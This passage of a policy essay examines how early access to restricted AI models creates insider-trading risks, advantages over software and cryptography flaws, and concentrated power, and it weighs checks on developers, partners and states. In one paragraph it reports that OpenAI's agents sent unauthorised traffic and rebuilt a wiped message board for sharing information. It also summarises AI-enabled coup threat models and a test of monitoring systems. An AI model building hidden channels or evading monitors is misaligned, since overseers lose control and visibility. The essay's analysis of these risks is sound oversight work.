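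Anthropic's decision in May to loosen its confidentiality terms was good for security, but it may have weakened the legal case against a partner that trades on a finding, because it is harder to argue that the partner owes Anthropic secrecy when Anthropic lets it tell the press. Partners must still follow coordinated disclosure, but agreeing to give a maker time for repairs doesn't clearly bar them from selling the maker's shares.

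European law avoids this problem by barring the partner from trading on a flaw that isn't public and would significantly affect the price, regardless of whom the partner deceived. The same rule would make it harder for an independent finder like MedSec to trade legally in Europe, though MedSec could argue that testing a product anyone can buy is research based on public information.

The maker's duty to disclose also differs between the EU and the US. A listed company in the EU must publish inside information that directly concerns it as soon as possible, but it can delay to protect a legitimate interest, such as finishing a patch, if it keeps the information confidential. US law imposes no general duty to disclose every material fact. In both places, ordinary investors can therefore end up buying shares during an embargo from people who know about the flaw, which makes the ban on insider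 trading more important.

### The Mythos leak and bets on release dates

A coming model release can move the shares of companies that never had a flaw. On 26 March 2026, reporters found a draft announcement of Claude Mythos in a data store that Anthropic had left open, and cybersecurity shares fell the next day. Awesome Capital (2026) recorded falls of 6.0% for CrowdStrike, 4.7% for Zscaler, 4.6% for Palo Alto Networks and 2.7% for an industry-wide fund. Tenable was down 8.3% when Hargreaves Lansdown reported on the fall that afternoon. The S&P 500 index of large US companies lost about 1%, according to ThreatCluster's *Cybersecurity Stocks Plummet Amid Anthropic's AI Model Leak*, so the wider market's decline does not explain roughly five points of CrowdStrike's fall.

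Analysts at the bank Berenberg thought the reported abilities were not new in principle. Even if the analysts were right and the market overreacted, anyone who foresaw the reaction could have profited. Anthropic confirmed that "early access customers" were already testing the model, so people at several companies knew of it before the market did. There is no public evidence that any of them traded. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks became launch partners eleven days later.

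An Anthropic employee who bet against CrowdStrike before the leak would have been trading on one company's secret in another company's shares. In April 2024 a California jury found Matthew Panuwat liable for this kind of trading, in the first case where the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) argued that it was insider trading, according to *Panuwat Insider Trading Verdict Foreshadows More Civil and Criminal Enforcement* (2024). Panuwat had learned that Pfizer would buy his employer, the drug company Medivation, and bought options in a similar company. Medivation's trading policy covered other companies' securities, which helped the SEC's case. An equally broad policy at an AI developer would make it easier to prove that its employees had a duty not to trade this way.

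The developer's own trading is harder to classify. If Anthropic had decided to short security companies before announcing Mythos, it would not have deceived its employees or the source of the information, which was Anthropic itself. Under the EU regulation, a trader may use knowledge of its own decision to trade, but that exemption doesn't obviously cover knowledge of its decision to release a product.

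Anthropic's own shares raise a simpler issue. They have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO*, so employees who know about an important unreleased model can't trade them freely. In July Reuters relayed a report that Anthropic was considering requiring all staff to sell on schedules set in advance, a rule companies typically apply only to executives and some finance and legal staff. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) mentions a class of shares held mainly by strategic business partners. A partner that owns Anthropic shares and tests its next model has two reasons to keep its security and investment teams separate.

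Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* points out that preset selling plans don't cover bets on when a model will come out. People place these bets on prediction markets, where contracts pay out if an event happens. Seward & Kissel's *When Content Becomes Confidential* distinguishes people who win by analysing public information better than others from those who win because they control the outcome. A fund with a strong model belongs to the first group, and an employee who helps choose the release date belongs to the second.

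OpenAI fired an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company's policies forbid using such information for personal gain. OpenAI didn't name the employee or disclose the trades. Ground News' *OpenAI Fires Employee for Insider Trading on Prediction Markets* describes 77 suspicious positions since March 2023. In one cluster, 13 new accounts bet $309,486 in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its ChatGPT browser. The timing is suspicious, but nobody has shown that insiders owned those accounts.

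Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that prediction markets have tried to attract people with inside information because their bets add a "signal". By Hirshleifer's reasoning, that signal has little value unless somebody can act on it. Defenders might prepare for a dangerous model if they knew its release date, but the developer could tell them directly.

Prediction markets can punish insiders themselves. Fortune (2026) reported that Kalshi gave a two-year suspension and a $20,000 fine to a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast over about $4,000 of trades, and alerted federal regulators. US commodities law has an anti-fraud rule modelled on the one for securities, so trading on an employer's confidential information can be illegal in these markets too. The EU regulation applies to financial instruments on European venues and may not cover a bet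 on an offshore platform.

No US or EU regulator appears to have issued guidance on whether an early-access partner may trade on a model's findings. The SEC's recent statements concern other problems. Its enforcement chief, David Woodcock, said in October that the agency was examining what AI companies tell investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). The agency also plans to check whether financial firms are ready for AI-driven cyberattacks, according to Law360's *SEC To Check Firms' Preparedness For AI Cyberattacks*.

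### JPMorganChase's information barriers

JPMorganChase is the only bank among Project Glasswing's launch partners. Its security staff could use Mythos Preview to look for software flaws while other staff traded shares in companies that make or rely on the affected software.

Banks handle such conflicts with information barriers, which keep confidential information away from people who could trade on it. US law requires brokers to have written procedures to prevent misuse of this information. A firm can defend a trade by showing that the person who made it didn't know the information and that the firm had reasonable policies to prevent its use. The EU regulation contains a similar defence.

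Neither Anthropic nor JPMorganChase appears to have said publicly what barriers applied to Mythos findings. The bank probably used its existing ones, but barriers designed for mergers may work badly for security flaws. A merger team knows from the start which companies it must keep secret, but a security engineer who finds a flaw in a common library may not realise that it affects a listed company. The engineer would also naturally tell senior risk managers, who may oversee trading as well. The bank could test its barriers by checking whether its trading in affected companies changed after its engineers confirmed serious flaws.

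It is also unclear whether any trading firm has used a restricted model to choose its investments. Anthropic described Glasswing as defensive work, so picking shares would have been outside the programme's purpose. But someone reading usage logs might struggle to tell a security review of a supplier from research into whether to sell that supplier's shares.

### Trading bans, simultaneous release, logs and reports to regulators

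A ban on all trading by early-access partners would be simple, but unworkable for a bank that buys and sells most large US shares every day. A narrower ban could cover only the people who see findings or release plans. Anthropic could add one sentence to its agreements that allows partners to share findings for defence but forbids them to trade on those findings or let others do so. That would restore the duty that looser confidentiality may have removed, and a court could enforce it without a new law.

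Simultaneous release works well for news about models. A developer could announce a model's existence and abilities after markets close, on the day its first partners get access, and still restrict who uses it. If Anthropic had done this with Mythos, security companies' shares might have fallen just as far, but early-access customers would not have known first. Simultaneous release works less well for software flaws, because attackers would learn of them before there is a patch.

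An access log would record who saw each finding and when. Investigators could compare it with trading records, much as they already do after a merger. Logging doesn't reveal the flaw to anyone else, and it covers both flaws and releases. It wouldn't catch an engineer who mentions a finding to a friend, unless the friend's trades were unusual enough to attract attention.

Reporting market-moving findings to the regulator in advance gives hackers another target. *Price Revelation from Insider Trading*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, warns that the financial system already entrusts information to central custodians that can fail to keep it secure. In 2016 hackers broke into the SEC's filing system and read companies' unpublished results, and the SEC later accused traders of making at least $4.1 million from them. It would be safer for developers and partners to keep the logs themselves and hand over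 the relevant part when a regulator investigates a suspicious trade.

The best option for partners is therefore a contractual trading ban backed by logs, combined with an early public announcement of each new model. These measures don't affect an outsider who uses a publicly available model to find a flaw in a company's product and then shorts the company's shares. Congress could require such a trader to tell the company and then wait, say, 30 days before trading. This would reduce the reward for examining products that nobody else checks, but it would give the company a chance to write a patch before anyone could profit from announcing the flaw.

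## Does knowing first turn into lasting power?

Concentrated power here means the ability of a few people to impose outcomes on others without an effective check. A fund that trades on a model's finding takes money from other traders, but it can't make them do anything. A developer that could secretly read a ministry's email would have some concentrated power if no court, regulator or rival could find out and stop it, but much less if the ministry patched its software the following week.

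### Four routes from a finding to power

The most direct way to gain power from a finding is to use it against somebody. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, used four Windows zero-days to help reach the machines controlling Iran's uranium centrifuges, and probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. The attack delayed Iran's programme without ending it, and Microsoft patched the flaws in 2010 after researchers obtained a copy of the worm.

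Secret flaws are more useful for spying than for making threats. A ministry that doesn't know about a flaw can't fix it, so a spy may read its email for years. But someone who threatens to shut down a power grid reveals that there is a way in, and Madhavapeddy's experience with OCaml suggests that a hint may be enough for a model to find the flaw.

A second route to lasting power is commercial dependence on the developer. A company that has rebuilt its security work around a restricted model needs continued access even after it has patched everything the model has found. The developer could use that need to raise prices or demand better terms. This power lasts longer than any single finding, but it ends once the customer can switch to a comparable model.

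Developers can also gain bargaining power with governments, because they know about weaknesses that officials need to hear about and can choose which agency to brief or equip. But the US government can block their models, which leaves them in a poor position to dictate terms to it. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, likened the NSA's oversight of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime". The administration has rejected or pulled back several models, according to Constantin's *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (2026).

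The last route to lasting power is influence over which countries get protection. Whoever controls access to a model decides which countries' hospitals and banks can use it to search for flaws first, and can ask for something in return.

### The case that the danger is serious

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine how a small group could use AI to seize control of a state. They identify three new risk factors: AI systems that are openly loyal to a leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to abilities that would help a coup succeed. Their argument about exclusive access has four main premises:

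1. Advanced AI will be very good at tasks that help people seize power, including hacking, weapons design, political strategy and persuasion.
2. Few organisations can build such AI, and one of them may pull far ahead once AI can do AI research better than people.
3. The organisation's leaders, or government officials, could reserve the best systems for themselves and give security as the reason.
4. AI could do work that would otherwise need many people, any of whom might refuse or warn others.

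Privileged knowledge makes the first and third premises more worrying. Davidson and colleagues suggest that plotters could take control of a military's autonomous weapons by hacking them. A secret stock of known flaws in those weapons would help the plotters, and strict limits on who could see the flaws would also exclude people who might object.

Insiders may also hold findings that no outsider knows exist. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models "in recent months", their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not identify the affected cryptography, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

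So for an unknown period, a few people at two companies and in the US government knew of weaknesses that the owners of the affected systems didn't know about. People plotting to seize power would not have reported the weaknesses to the government. But without the dates, the public can't check how promptly the companies reported them.

Outsiders also struggled to judge the danger. On 2 December US agencies said jointly that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). Its guidance told them to remove several encryption methods, including some that ordinary websites use. Experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms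 quickly (Geller 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). After a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets, the companies and the administration coordinated their statements (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay 2026, *The world is not ending*).

Publishing results lets outside experts judge how dangerous they are. After two weeks of rumours that AI had broken a major encryption standard, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography on 30 November. Cryptographers could then see that the new quantum attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe, and they concluded that it was no threat (Martin 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). They can't assess the weaknesses that the two companies are keeping secret, so everyone else has to trust the people who know about them.

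The leaders of a developer may not know everything their own systems have found. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from its agents in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had used to share information, but the agents built a new one within days of evaluations restarting. An employee who found the board could have copied its contents before anyone in charge knew it existed.

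### The case that the advantage is short-lived

The argument for lasting power is weakest where it depends on one organisation staying far ahead. In October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's general index of ability, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 just behind them (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A customer whom Anthropic treated badly could therefore turn to OpenAI or Google. If one company hid a flaw, a rival's model might well find it too.

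Open-weight models, which no developer can switch off, are further behind. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compared general ability by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had matched each open model's score. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* made similar comparisons for hacking.

| Open-weight model | Ability | Months behind | Measured by |
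|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese leader in December | General | 3 (93 days) | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo, the US leader in December | General | 6 (177 days) | Raschka |
| GLM-5.3, the leader on hacking in October | Hacking | 6 to 7 | Barry |
| GLM-5.2, the leader on hacking in June | Hacking | 4 to 7 | AISI |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for earlier open models, so the gap in hacking ability had narrowed by the summer. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, but judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

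These gaps also grow between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later only because time had passed. This may be why GLM-5.3 appears more than four months behind on Barry's measure, even though it came out four months after Mythos Preview.

A holder's power is also limited because it can't repair a flaw for everyone and keep using it. An agency that leaves a flaw open for its own use can still lose that use if the maker finds the flaw too.

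Both limits are weaker than they look for people inside a developer. The figures compare public models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and open models take another six months to match it, insiders are nine months ahead of anyone relying on open models. The models that found the weaknesses in cryptography had not been released.

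Those weaknesses will also outlast most software flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to replace the cryptography in their own systems by the first half of 2027. The US and British authorities aim to finish the wider move by the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). If everyone meets these dates, the two companies will have protected themselves about three and a half years before the wider move is complete. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later.

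Using such a weakness may also require a lot of computing power. According to Constantin's summary of VandeHei's report, AI companies told the NSA that they could plausibly break encryption with more computing power. If so, publishing the method would not immediately let everyone use it. For some years, it might be useful only to states and a few companies with enormous data centres.

### When faster discovery outweighs shorter life

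A holder can stay powerful even though each flaw soon expires, as long as a model keeps finding replacements. At a steady rate of discovery,

usable stock = findings per month × average life in months

If a model finds 100 flaws a month and each stays usable for two months on average, the holder has a stock of 200 usable flaws. Suppose a better model finds 1,000 a month, but patches and rival discoveries cut the average life to half a month. The stock rises to 500, because the rate of discovery is ten times higher and the average life is only four times shorter. In general, the stock grows when the rate of discovery rises by a larger factor than the average life falls.

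| Findings a month | Average life | Usable stock | Stock one month after losing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 months | 200 | 121 |
| 1,000 | 15 days | 500 | 68 |
| 1,000 | 6 days | 200 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 days | 100 | 0 |

The last column assumes that each flaw is equally likely to expire on any given day. The stock of 500 falls below the stock of 200 after about 18 days. When flaws expire sooner, power depends less on the list of flaws and more on continued access to the model. A developer can disarm a misbehaving partner within weeks by cutting off its access, but nobody can do the same to the developer without controlling the developer's internal systems.

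In practice, flaws still last much longer than half a month, at least in open-source software. In early November, up to 4,458 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers had no known patch, equal to six months of reports at its average of about 740 a month. Faster discovery is therefore likely to increase the stock of unpatched flaws until repairs speed up considerably.

But the size of a stock of flaws is a poor measure of power. Suppose each flaw independently has a 1% chance of giving access to a particular ministry's systems. With 200 flaws, the chance that at least one works is 87%. With 500 it is 99%, so the extra 300 are useful mainly as a reserve.

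For weaknesses in cryptography, by contrast, the count understates the holder's power. If a model found one every six months and each lasted about four years, the stock would be only eight. But a single one could expose more messages than hundreds of ordinary flaws, and its holder would have years to use it. The case for lasting power is therefore much stronger for cryptography than for browsers or phones.

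### Which countries get protection

Anthropic's own ban covers Chinese and Russian firms, but the June export directive barred all foreign nationals. On 26 June the US government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026), which cites a Commerce Department letter that Reuters saw. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies and institutions regained access.

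ChinaTechNews' *US Allows Release of Anthropic's AI Model Amid National Security Concerns* (2026) explains that the administration feared military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere would misuse the models. At the government's request, OpenAI also delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6, limited it to vetted partners and shared the partners' details with the authorities. The US government therefore learned which organisations had access to two rival developers' best models, something neither developer could know alone.

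Excluding a country's firms also affects people elsewhere who use their products. The Chinese makers in Mosk's study had to search with weaker models, so some of the harm falls on a Kenyan mobile operator that uses Huawei equipment, although nobody has accused the operator of anything.

Governments describe their aims very differently:

- **United States:** NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director stated in December that American leadership in AI is "essential to the security of our digital infrastructure". They described an unprecedented partnership with the leading US AI companies and infrastructure operators.
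- **United Kingdom:** British authorities share the American goal of moving to quantum-resistant encryption by the start of 2031.
- **European Union:** The European Commission wants more AI capacity of its own. In February 2025 it announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres.
- **China:** In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the government opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, as well as technological monopolies.
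- **Russia:** In November 2023 President Putin called a Western monopoly in AI unacceptable and dangerous.

The Chinese and Russian complaints are self-interested, and China's own rules give its ministry early knowledge of flaws. But neutral countries can share the worry about depending on Washington. The June directive also cut off allies, and the December findings went first to the US government. Other governments may have received private briefings, but a country that learned of the weaknesses from the news started preparing later than the United States.

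Central banks and regulators face the same dependence on a smaller scale. A foreign central bank that wanted to test its payment system with Anthropic's restricted models would need the company's approval and probably the goodwill of the US government. JPMorganChase could also know more than a bank supervisor about the weaknesses in the financial system.

This dependence should weaken as open models improve, but only if regulators have the staff and computing power to run them. Until then, allies have a strong reason to seek written guarantees of access, as the Eclipse Foundation proposed, or to pay for a capable model that the US government can't switch off.

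### Which checks would work against whom

The main proposed checks work differently against each kind of holder.

| Check | Developer | Partner | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing who has internal access | Useful if outsiders can verify it | Little use unless it also covers findings | Weak, because agencies can classify the answer |
| Keeping decision records | Strong if the law requires it | Strong if the contract requires it | Useful if legislators can read them |
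| Separating finding from use | Partial, because the developer keeps the model | Strong | Strong, but needs a law |
| Letting several bodies refuse | Strong if they can inspect | Strong, because the developer can cut off access | Strong only if some of them are outside the executive |

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report how their internal models differ from public ones, what the internal models are used for and who has access to them. Developers would state roughly how many employees have access, their seniority and any tiers of restriction. They would update their reports every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. Sensitive details would go only to regulators or trusted evaluators.

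Some of the legal basis for disclosure already exists. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for information on how developers have used their models. But SB 53 and the EU code don't specify what developers should disclose about internal deployments. Charnock and colleagues also don't include access in their four priority disclosures, which is a mistake if the worry is a few insiders taking control.

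A report on who can use a model also doesn't show what they have found. Outsiders would not have learned about the weaknesses in cryptography from such a report, although a report of a jump in the model's abilities might have prompted a regulator to ask. Developers should also tell a regulator how many serious findings they hold that the affected parties don't know about, and how old each one is. These figures would show whether undisclosed findings were accumulating, without describing any flaw.

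Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't easily verify such reports. As an encouraging example, they note that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to their most capable internal models. Separately, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. It is harder to mislead evaluators with this kind of access than people who only read a form, but METR depends on the companies' cooperation and can't order them to stop anything.

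Rosenbacke and colleagues want each important decision recorded before anyone acts on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether the decision could be reversed. If a weakness was kept secret, the record would name the person who chose that. An outside supervisor would read the whole record. The public would always know that the record existed and would get a summary, with a stated reason and time limit for anything withheld.

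A record like this would deter executives who worry about having to explain themselves later. It would do little against people who expect to control the courts and regulators afterwards, so it must be combined with a way to stop them in time. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a supervisor with the authority to stop a decision, and argue that nobody should rely on that authority until someone has used or tested it.

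Separating the people who find flaws from those who could use them works best at partner organizations. A contract can require a bank's security team to send each finding to the software's maker within days and keep it from the bank's traders and sales staff. The separation is less reliable within an AI developer, because anyone who can run the model can look for the flaw again. It would matter most within a state, but only a law could reliably stop the NSA's hackers from using what its defenders find.

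Davidson and colleagues favour sharing powerful capabilities among several independent parties, so that no small group has them alone. Giving each party a veto over disclosure would keep flaws secret for longer, while giving each a veto over continued secrecy would mean that a flaw stays hidden only if all of them agree. The US equities board decides by majority vote, but if it needed a unanimous vote to keep a flaw secret, the Treasury alone could force disclosure.

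Requiring a unanimous vote would make it much harder for the intelligence agencies to keep flaws secret. If each of the board's ten members independently agreed to keep a flaw 90% of the time, all ten would agree only 35% of the time. But the members aren't independent, because they all answer to the president. Stopping a president who wanted to misuse a stock of flaws would require giving the power to refuse to a court, Congress or an outside judge like the one who oversees Britain's process.
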